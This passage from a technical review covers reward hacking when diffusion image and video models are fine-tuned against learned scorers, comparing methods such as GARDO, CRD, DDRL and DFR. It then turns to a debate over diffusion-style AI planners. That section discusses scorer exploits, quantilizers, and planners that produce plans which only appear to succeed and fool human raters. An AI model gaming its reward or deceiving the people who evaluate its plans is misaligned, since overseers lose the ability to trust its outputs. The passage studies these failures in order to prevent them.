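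Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because their annotators had mainly judged agreement with the prompt. TextNorm's formula may also be a reason. If a scorer adds the same bonus to an image whatever the prompt, the bonus multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor and cancels. The reward therefore doesn't change when a model makes every picture glossier or uglier. This blocks one kind of exploit, but it means TextNorm needs a separate reward for quality. TextNorm also needs a score for every alternative prompt, in addition to the real one.

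### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image slows learning, because it also discourages improvements that the scorer rates correctly. The method in *GARDO* applies the penalty only to images whose high reward looks suspicious. It optimizes one reward and uses the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as checks. Let w(x) be the share of the other images in the batch that score lower than x. The suspicion score is then

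U(x) = w(x) on the optimized reward − average of w(x) on the two checks

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text rendering but only 30% and 20% on the checks has U = 0.70. The KL penalty applies to about the 10% of images with the highest U. Because U is computed from ranks, the three scorers don't need a common scale.

GARDO also makes three other changes:

- It replaces the reference model with the current model when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps.
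- It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, measured with the vision network DINOv3. Unusual images thus earn more, but only if they already score above average.
- It no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can inflate tiny differences in score. This change alone helped only a little.

The following results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are the most useful held-out scores here because GARDO does not use them as checks.

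| Training | GenEval (target) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reaches the target as fast as training with no penalty and avoids most of the damage, although HPSv3 still ends below its starting value. The variety bonus accounts for part of the improvement. The run with a penalty on every image has the best held-out scores but had not reached the target. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty did reach 0.95 with little loss of image quality, but it took more than 5,000 steps, so GARDO's clearest advantage is speed.

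Selective penalties also help with things that the pretrained model almost never draws. After GARDO training on pictures of one to nine objects, the model drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, up from 1% for the pretrained model. The figure was 28% after training without a penalty and 9% after training with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 on every image.

The suspicion score catches an exploit only if the checks score it low. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the optimized reward and 90% on both checks, U is only 0.05. The image then probably escapes the KL penalty, whereas an ordinary penalty would have counted against it. This could realistically happen with structural flaws such as duplicated limbs, because the aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing on them in Hong and colleagues' test. A check such as ArtifactReward, which targets a specific flaw, would be more likely to flag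 these images, but a developer has to know about the flaw first. Extra scorers also take more compute, and it is still unclear whether the method is practical for video, where scorers are much larger.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the reward to set the strength of the penalty, so they need no extra scorers. Their method, CRD, matches log ratios to rewards much as PRDP does, but for a group of images instead of a pair. It estimates the log ratios from denoising losses and trains the model until the differences between the images' log ratios, multiplied by β, match the differences between their rewards.

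CRD adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, with a weight of r(x) · β for rewards between 0 and 1. The weight for an image that scores 0.9 is nine times the weight for one that scores 0.1. Low-scoring images can therefore change quickly, while high-scoring ones, including any exploits, stay closer to the pretrained model. An exploit that gets high scores from every available scorer still gets a strong penalty, but so does an excellent image. Once most images score near 1, as happens late in GenEval training, the method applies nearly the same penalty to all of them.

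CRD trains without classifier-free guidance, and the pretrained model makes much worse images without it, so CRD pulls the tuned model toward the pretrained model with guidance. But guidance reduces variety and can oversaturate colors, and the tuned model may inherit both faults.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CRD raised the GenEval score to 0.93 and slightly improved three held-out preference scores on unrelated prompts. When trained for text rendering, CRD reached 0.92 and its ImageReward score stayed at 0.87, while DiffusionNFT reached 0.97 but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty balanced the two scores about as well as CRD, so CRD's main advantage over it is faster training. Zhu and colleagues found that scaling the pull by the reward sped up learning with little loss of quality, but they did not collect human ratings.

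### The cost of moving the reference

GARDO resets its reference model because a fixed one increasingly holds back a model that has improved. But after each reset, the penalty no longer counts the drift that has already occurred. If each round of training reaches the exact optimum, which then becomes the new reference, the tilts accumulate as they do in repeated rounds of training without a penalty. After K rounds, the result is the tilted distribution with β divided by K. In the three-class example with β = 1, exploits make up 1.3% of images after one round, 57% after two, and nearly all after four. A KL threshold that triggers a reset limits the drift in each round but not the total.

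Real runs stop well short of this limit, and GARDO's extra penalties on suspicious images slow the process. In its text-rendering results, other measures still fell slightly as accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps. HPSv3 dropped from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and variety from 21.6 to 21.0.

Zhu and colleagues saw a much worse case with CRD, which computes its log ratios against a running average of recent models. When this average followed the current model too quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well with the text reader. CRD therefore updates the average slowly. It also keeps the fixed, guided pretrained model as a second anchor, because a moving reference alone does not limit total drift.

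### Anchoring to data instead of a model

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the main problem is that the usual penalty, the reverse KL, compares the tuned and pretrained models on noisy images that the tuned model produces. As training moves these images away from the pretraining data, the pretrained model's predictions for them become unreliable, and matching those predictions no longer keeps the output natural.

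Their evidence comes from Cosmos2.5, a video model from NVIDIA. They trained it with Flow-GRPO and a KL weight of 0.1, far above the usual value. The KL divergence leveled off midway through training, but noise textures later appeared in the videos. So a stable divergence does not guarantee good videos. The result is weaker evidence for their explanation, because a divergence can be stable without being small, and even a moderate one allows outputs that are rare under the pretrained model.

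Their method, DDRL, uses the forward KL, which averages over real data instead of the model's own output. Minimizing KL(p_data || p_θ) amounts to training with the ordinary denoising loss, so the whole method adds that loss to reinforcement learning:

1. Take a prompt and a real video for it.
2. Generate a group of videos with the current model, score them and compute their advantages.
3. Add noise to the real video and compute the denoising loss on it.
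4. Update the weights to lower this loss and to make the denoising steps of high-scoring videos more probable.

The anchor is a dataset, so no copy of the pretrained model has to stay in memory. If the original data are unavailable, the pretrained model can generate substitute videos or images in advance.

Ye and colleagues prove that a version of this objective has the right optimum. It is

E_{p_θ}[−exp(−(r(x) − M)/β)] − KL(p_data || p_θ), where M = β log E_{p_data}[exp(r(x)/β)]

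Setting the derivative with respect to p_θ(x) to zero gives p_θ(x) = p_data(x) exp((r(x) − M)/β), which is the tilted distribution with real data in place of p_ref. The exponential keeps the transformed reward below zero, so an extreme score is rewarded little more than a good one.

The practical method drops this exponential and uses ordinary advantages. With the plain reward r/β, the same calculation gives a different optimum:

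p(x) = β p_data(x) / (m − r(x))

The constant m is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-class example with β = 1, about 80% of this distribution is exploits, compared with 1.3% of the tilted distribution, because the forward KL is weak at keeping out strange outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the practical method works. A likelier reason is that training on real videos keeps the shared weights good at denoising, which makes noise textures and similar damage harder to learn.

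The experiments are the largest in this literature and used about a million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5 models with 2 and 14 billion parameters on two learned rewards. Fifteen researchers then cast about 9,600 votes comparing pairs of videos, without knowing which method had made them. The table shows the results for text-to-video generation with VideoAlign, which rates visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. The last column is the share of comparisons that each method won against DDRL minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

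| Model | Method | VideoAlign (target) | Preference against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No fine-tuning | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| 2 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| 2 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 |
| 2 billion | DDRL | 0.604 | |
| 14 billion | No fine-tuning | 0.359 | −8.4 |
| 14 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.476 | −6.7 |
| 14 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.494 | −4.9 |
| 14 billion | DDRL | 0.555 | |

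On the smaller model, DanceGRPO reached a much higher reward than DDRL, but people liked its videos less. Its score for agreement with the prompt fell by 16%, while its other scores rose. Across all models, rewards and kinds of input, DDRL won all 24 comparisons like those in the last column. With only about 400 votes per comparison, a single five-point gap could easily be chance, but DDRL is unlikely to have won all 24 by chance.

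These runs lasted 128 training rounds because longer training made the other methods' results worse. After 256 rounds, people preferred the original model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, but still preferred DDRL's videos to the original's. Ye and colleagues used more than 15% of their compute to tune the other methods, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the method from the benefit of real data. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using only images from the pretrained model as the anchor. DDRL reached a text accuracy of 0.82, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.85, but voters preferred its images by 22 percentage points. Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the picture around large, centered captions. Both methods stayed close to the same pretrained model, so where the divergence is measured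 seems to matter, although the small difference in accuracy may explain part of the preference.

The extra denoising loss adds some computation, but Ye and colleagues found that evaluating it once per generated video was enough. With that setting, DDRL needs about half as many network evaluations as Flow-GRPO. Ye and colleagues also suggest using the denoising loss on real data as a warning sign for any method, since a tuned model's outputs usually show reward hacking if this loss has risen by more than 10%.

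An anchor made of data is limited by what the data contains. A dataset with many pictures of lettering offers little protection against a model that writes "six turtles" instead of drawing them, and a dataset with no dolphins on bicycles doesn't help the model draw that scene. DDRL also doesn't match the anchor to the scorer. A dataset of natural videos keeps the output natural, but the scorer may not have been trained on ratings of similar videos.

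### Penalizing changes in the whole distribution

The usual KL penalty compares denoising steps, so it is only indirectly related to the variety of the finished images. Passaro and colleagues add a penalty that depends on the images themselves. Their method, DFR, maximizes

E[r(x)] − λ R(p_θ) − β KL(p_θ || p_ref)

where R measures a loss of variety or a distance from the pretrained model's images. R depends on the whole distribution, but training needs a reward for each image. DFR gets one by asking how much R would change if the model produced slightly more images like x. It adds this quantity, with the sign reversed, to the image's advantage. Nothing has to be differentiated through a scorer or feature network, so the method also works with rewards such as text recognition.

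One version of R, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), gives each image the extra reward

E_{x′ ~ p_θ}‖x − x′‖^b − E_{y ~ p_ref}‖x − y‖^b, with b between 0 and 2

The first average favors images unlike the model's other images for the same prompt, and the second favors images close to the pretrained model's. Suppose each image is a single number, the pretrained model produces −1 and 1 equally often, and the tuned model now produces only 0. With b = 1, another image at 0 gets an extra reward of −1, while an image at 1 gets an extra reward of 0. This difference encourages the model to produce the lost images again.

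DFR-MMD computes these distances on the model's latents, using eight images per prompt from the pretrained model for comparison. DFR-FD compares the mean and covariance of features from other vision networks. DFR-DS uses DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look to people, and rewards only variety.

Passaro and colleagues built all three versions on RAM and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three random seeds. Reward hacking tends to get worse as training continues, so they compared models when each first reached the same target reward. They measured drift as the FID between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' images for the same prompt, and variety as the average DreamSim distance between images. They calculated variety using a part of DreamSim that no version used in training.

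| Method | Drift at GenEval 0.96 | Variety at GenEval 0.96 | Drift at text accuracy 0.96 | Variety at text accuracy 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | | 0.302 | | 0.258 |
| KL alone, best weight | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR-MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR-FD | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR-DS | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

At the same reward, all three versions preserve more variety than the KL penalty alone. On GenEval, they recover between 15% and 40% of the variety that fine-tuning with KL alone removed, so even the best version leaves the model much less varied than it was before fine-tuning. All three also drift less than KL alone on GenEval, but only DFR-MMD and DFR-FD do so on text rendering. DFR-DS does not, as expected from a reward that only pushes images apart.

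A stronger KL penalty could not achieve the same result. On GenEval, RAM reached 0.96 with a KL weight of 2, 0.95 with a weight of 3, and 0.94 with a weight of 4. With a weight of 1, the model drifted more and also did not reach 0.96.

DFR adds 3–9% to the time for each training step and also needs more steps. At the same KL weight, it took roughly 40–60% longer than RAM to reach 0.95 on GenEval. Raising RAM's KL weight to 3 slowed training by about 30%, so DFR's extra time is moderate.

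Both targets in these tests were rule-based rewards. An object detector does not give higher scores to glossy faces or vivid colors, so the tests mainly measure loss of variety and drift that the reward does not penalize. They do not show how DFR handles a preference scorer that rewards a flaw. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also preserves the pretrained model's biases.

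## The dispute over diffusion as a model for safe planning

Some people see a guided image generator as a small-scale version of a safe AI planner. Such a planner would propose only plans that are realistic according to a learned model of the world, and a scorer would steer it toward good ones. Critics reply that the hard part is building a scorer that stays accurate under strong optimization. The two sides debated this online in 2022, a year before DDPO, DPOK and ReFL appeared, so neither could draw on experiments with reward fine-tuning.

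### From faces to values

The dispute began with an older claim that human values are fragile. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on errors in neural networks, gives the usual example. A powerful AI system that valued good experiences but lacked any equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single best moment.

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned this with an analogy to faces. A network trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. If networks can learn something as complicated as a face, they may also learn human values well enough that the remaining errors are tolerable. Grace discussed the fragility of values again in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

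Critics answered that the image a face classifier scores highest does not look like a face. They argued that a strong optimizer applied to a learned model of human values would likewise find something that scores well but nobody wants.

Some readers objected that nobody generates faces by searching for the highest-scoring image. They considered a GAN's most typical face to be the one it produces when every noise value is zero, and that face looks normal. The critics focused on the highest-scoring image because a planner is supposed to find plans that score well. Similarly, someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, which might be a single word.

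The critics are right about direct optimization, since gradient ascent on a classifier's input produces colored static. High accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't rule out such failures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. An optimizer can find these points even though random sampling almost never does.

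### Planning by denoising

Defenders of the analogy replied that a diffusion model combines a generator, which has learned what realistic images look like, with a scorer that picks out the requested kind, so it does not maximize "faciness".

A diffusion planner would apply the same method to plans. Its output is a trajectory τ, a sequence of states s and actions a. During training, the planner learns to remove noise from trajectories recorded from people or simulated with a learned world model. To plan, it starts from noise and denoises a whole trajectory, while a scorer steers it toward good outcomes. Its target is

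p(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

which is the tilted distribution with trajectories in place of images.

Critics pointed out that this still optimizes the scorer, though with a pull toward the prior. The formula supports their point, since classifier guidance at scale s targets the tilted distribution with β = 1/s, and even ordinary conditioning, at s = 1, favors images that the classifier scores highly. The defenders are right that guidance doesn't search for the single highest-scoring image unless β is close to zero. Both sides were describing the same distribution, and the important questions are how small β is and how large the scorer's errors are.

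Extra sampling compute can cause this kind of failure when a search uses it to raise the score. In the three-class example, best-of-n selects mostly exploits once n reaches 10,000, although every candidate is an ordinary sample. The defenders also claimed that no amount of sampling compute would cause such a failure. This is roughly true if the compute goes to extra denoising steps, which stop helping after a few dozen.

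They dismissed an excessive guidance scale as a bad setting, like building a good system and then deliberately crippling it. But developers have good reason to raise the scale. Dhariwal and Nichol's unlabeled ImageNet model needed a scale of 10 to produce recognizable classes. Raising the scale further can gradually damage the samples while some automatic scores are still rising, so a developer could easily go too far by accident.

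### Realistic plans for the wrong outcome

According to the defenders, one kind of failure is much more dangerous than the other. If the scorer has too much weight, the plan is too unrealistic to work. The dangerous failure is a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, like getting a realistic picture of a corpse after asking for a happy child. It happens when a strong generator produces plans and the scorer is too weak to tell the good ones from the bad.

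Image experiments strongly support the claim that a scorer can miss errors in realistic outputs. DiG-IN found realistic pictures that classifiers misread, and a model rewarded for drawing the right number of animals wrote the number in the picture instead. A better generator would not prevent these failures, because it would make the wrong pictures look realistic too.

The claim that unrealistic plans are harmless is much weaker, because someone may carry out an impossible plan, whereas an impossible face is only displayed. If a plan for running a chemical plant relies on a valve closing faster than any real valve can, following it could cause an explosion.

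Plans can also fail when the generator and the scorer are both exactly right. A trajectory's probability has two kinds of factors:

p_ref(τ) = p(s_0) · Π π(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here π is the probability of choosing an action, and P is the probability of the world's response to it. The planner controls only the actions, but tilting whole trajectories by reward also makes lucky responses more probable.

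Suppose a safe action is always worth 5, while a risky one is worth 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The prior chooses each action half the time, and β = 1. The safe action then has weight e⁵, about 148, and the risky one has weight 0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99, about 221. The planner therefore chooses the risky action 60% of the time, and nearly every risky trajectory it generates includes the outcome worth 10. Its plans have an average predicted value of about 8.0, but carrying them out yields an average of about 2.1, less than the 2.55 from choosing at random.

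A planner can avoid this by tilting only the choice of actions and leaving the model's predictions of the environment's responses unchanged. Image generation does not have this problem because the sampler produces the whole image, and no environment can respond differently.

### Typical plans and good plans

Critics accept that a pull toward the prior keeps images realistic, but they object that it does so by favoring typical outputs over better ones. That works for faces, because users usually want an ordinary face. But a very good future might look strange from today's perspective, and a planner restricted to familiar plans might never reach it.

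They add that the prior would in practice restrict plans more than outcomes. No world model can reliably predict the distant results of an unfamiliar plan, so the planner would have to stay close to what people have done before. A familiar goal, such as eliminating a disease, could still require an unfamiliar plan. A familiar plan could have unfamiliar results if a very capable system carried it out at scale.

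The earlier rule for rare exploits also applies to rare good plans. At β = 0.5, a good plan a billion times rarer than the alternative needs a score advantage of 10.4 points to become equally probable, while an exploit 10,000 times rarer needs only 4.6. Lowering β to reduce the advantage the good plan needs also reduces the advantage the exploit needs. The prior measures how familiar a plan is, so it helps only when the bad plans are less familiar than the good ones.

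Image models show the same trade-off. In PRDP, a stronger penalty restored the held-out scores but lowered the target score. In the GARDO experiments, a KL penalty on every image made the model much worse at learning to draw ten objects, which the pretrained model almost never did.

However, typicality and quality don't always conflict. In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty preserved image quality that the reward did not measure, without lowering the final GenEval score. A prior over plans could similarly preserve ordinary precautions that nobody thought to include in the score. Models can also combine familiar parts in new ways, as with DDPO's dolphin on a bike, so a planner held fairly close to familiar steps might still combine them into an unfamiliar plan.

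Quantilizers are an earlier proposal for limiting optimization in this way. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that group becomes 1/q times as probable as before, so expected harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution, however wrong the value estimates are. With q = 1%, a disaster that the base distribution would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. The main objection is that a typical-looking action can still be harmful. For example, a person might well try to reach a goal by building a powerful AI system to maximize it, and that action would probably get a high estimated value. If one base action in 1,000 were of this kind,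 it could make up 10% of the quantilizer's choices. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use, because a risk of one in 10,000 per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions.

### A model that has never seen a face

One critic applied the typicality objection to image generation. The critic predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then guided with a face classifier, getting good faces would be very difficult or impossible, and attempts would mostly give strange and nightmarish results.

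The theory makes this plausible. In Guo and colleagues' simplified setting, guidance through an exact denoiser keeps samples in the subspace of the training images, so no guidance strength would produce faces that lay outside it. A real denoiser doesn't impose this strict boundary, but its errors can be large on images far from its training data. Increasing the guidance scale to compensate would give the classifier's errors more influence.

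Experiments with unusual scenes are a much easier test, because Stable Diffusion was trained on images of dolphins and bikes separately and only had to combine them. Flow-GRPO's improvement on 20 kinds of object absent from reward training doesn't test the prediction either, because the pretrained model could already generate many of those objects.

A direct test would need two diffusion models trained in the same way, one on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset with faces removed. The same classifier would guide both models at several guidance scales, and people would rate the results. Removing every face would be difficult because faces also appear in paintings, posters, reflections and statues. Missing even one face per 100,000 images would leave 10,000 in a dataset of a billion, which might be enough for the model to learn from. The researchers would also have to decide whether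 to keep animal faces.

Nightmarish results would confirm that guidance can't easily supply a category that the prior lacks. They would be weaker evidence about planning, because most new plans reuse familiar steps and few are as foreign to the planner as faces would be to a model whose prior lacks them. Good faces would count against the strong form of the typicality objection, provided that people judged their quality rather than relying only on the guiding classifier's score.

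### Retraining the planner and the scorer

Defenders answer the typicality objection by proposing to update the prior. A planner can train on trajectories it simulates with the world model, and so learn plans that no person has tried. Defenders also point out that people can imagine and plan for very unusual futures, although they learned from ordinary experience.

The effect depends on which rollouts the planner trains on. The planner could learn about new situations from a broad, unselected set without favoring high-scoring plans. But if the set contains mainly plans that scored well, each round of training moves the prior toward plans the scorer rates highly. The defenders acknowledged this bias and thought a developer could correct for it.

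Retraining without a correction removes the protection as well as the restriction, because the tilts accumulate as they do when fine-tuning repeatedly resets its reference model. CRD and GARDO both did well with a moving reference, but only when combined with other restraints.

The defenders also proposed improving the scorer alongside the planner. Critics had noted that a GAN's generator starts exploiting its discriminator, the network that judges its images, if the discriminator stops learning. The defenders asked why anyone would freeze the scorer, but developers of image models routinely do. DDPO, DRaFT and Flow-GRPO all train a generator against a fixed scorer, and the resulting exploits often resemble those the critics described.

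Updating the scorer should help if people can identify its mistakes. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward, which targets one known kind of mistake, made images more realistic. Adding more data alone is less reliable, since Ban and colleagues' model still exploited a scorer fitted to millions of votes.

The defenders also argued that recognition is easier than generation. Networks could classify images extremely well years before they could generate realistic ones, so a planner's scorer might become highly capable before its generator becomes dangerous. Later scorers give this argument little support, because several did no better than guessing when asked to tell clean images from ones with structural flaws. Checking a plan seems closer to checking a realistic picture for serious faults, which turned out to be much harder than recognizing a dog.

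One participant argued that diffusion planning was far worse than tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions, at finding rare plans with very large payoffs. But tree search can optimize so hard that it exploits errors in the world model. Defenders of diffusion planning replied that tree search would not scale as well as a fully neural planner. Image results can't settle which planning method is better, but noise optimization involves the same tradeoff, because it can reach more outputs and is therefore more prone to reward hacking.

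### Making the scorer robust

If developers could remove a scorer's exploitable errors, the prior would matter much less. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 disagreement between two AI risk researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, over whether such errors can be removed. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and doubted that any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

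Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimize

E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

where f_θ is the classifier, L is its loss, x is an image and y its correct label. As in Kawar and colleagues' work, the network trains on attacked images. When Madry and colleagues applied this to handwritten digits, successful attacks began to change what a person would see. An attack might delete part of the loop of a 9, for example, to make it a 7 or a 4.

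Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did something similar with photographs. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, measured as the distance between two images' pixel values, and then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changes that fooled these classifiers also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

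*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that the errors may be fixable, but warns that a scorer that is right on nearly all natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. The image results are encouraging but cover only small changes to photographs whose correct labels are known. A planner can propose something unlike any labeled example. There is also no obvious distance within which two plans must be equally good, since changing one number in a drug dose can make a good plan fatal.

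People made mistakes on the images in the photograph experiment, and a classifier that classifies images more as people do may make the same mistakes. Even a classifier that matched human judgment perfectly would let a planner exploit whatever misleads people.

### Judging plans instead of pictures

People are extremely good at recognizing faces. If a picture looks like a face to nearly everyone, it is a picture of a face for most purposes, so human ratings can serve as the correct answer. But a plan can look excellent and still turn out badly. Critics argued that even a large number of perfectly attentive human raters would reward plans whose results only looked good.

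The defenders asked why a planner would produce such deceptions. It could do so without intending to deceive, because optimization will favor convincing appearances if they are easier to achieve than real success and get the same score. A simple example is the image models that scored well by writing the requested number of animals in the picture instead of drawing that many. Anyone can see that mistake by looking at the picture, but experiments with human raters can't measure how often a planner would fool the raters.

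Mistakes are also more serious in planning. A developer can discard a bad picture and retrain the model, so an error rate of one in a million is excellent for an image generator, but it could be far too high for a system that makes many decisions, any of which might do permanent damage. Human voters preferred DDRL's videos on average, but an average gives very little information about the worst plan in a million.

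The defenders' main safeguard was to test the planner in a sealed simulation, where its mistakes would not affect the real world. They also noted that a planner can generate and check many more plans than it carries out. Both measures would catch plans that fail visibly. To catch a plan that only appears to succeed, the simulation would have to reproduce the hidden harm, and someone would have to know where to look for it.
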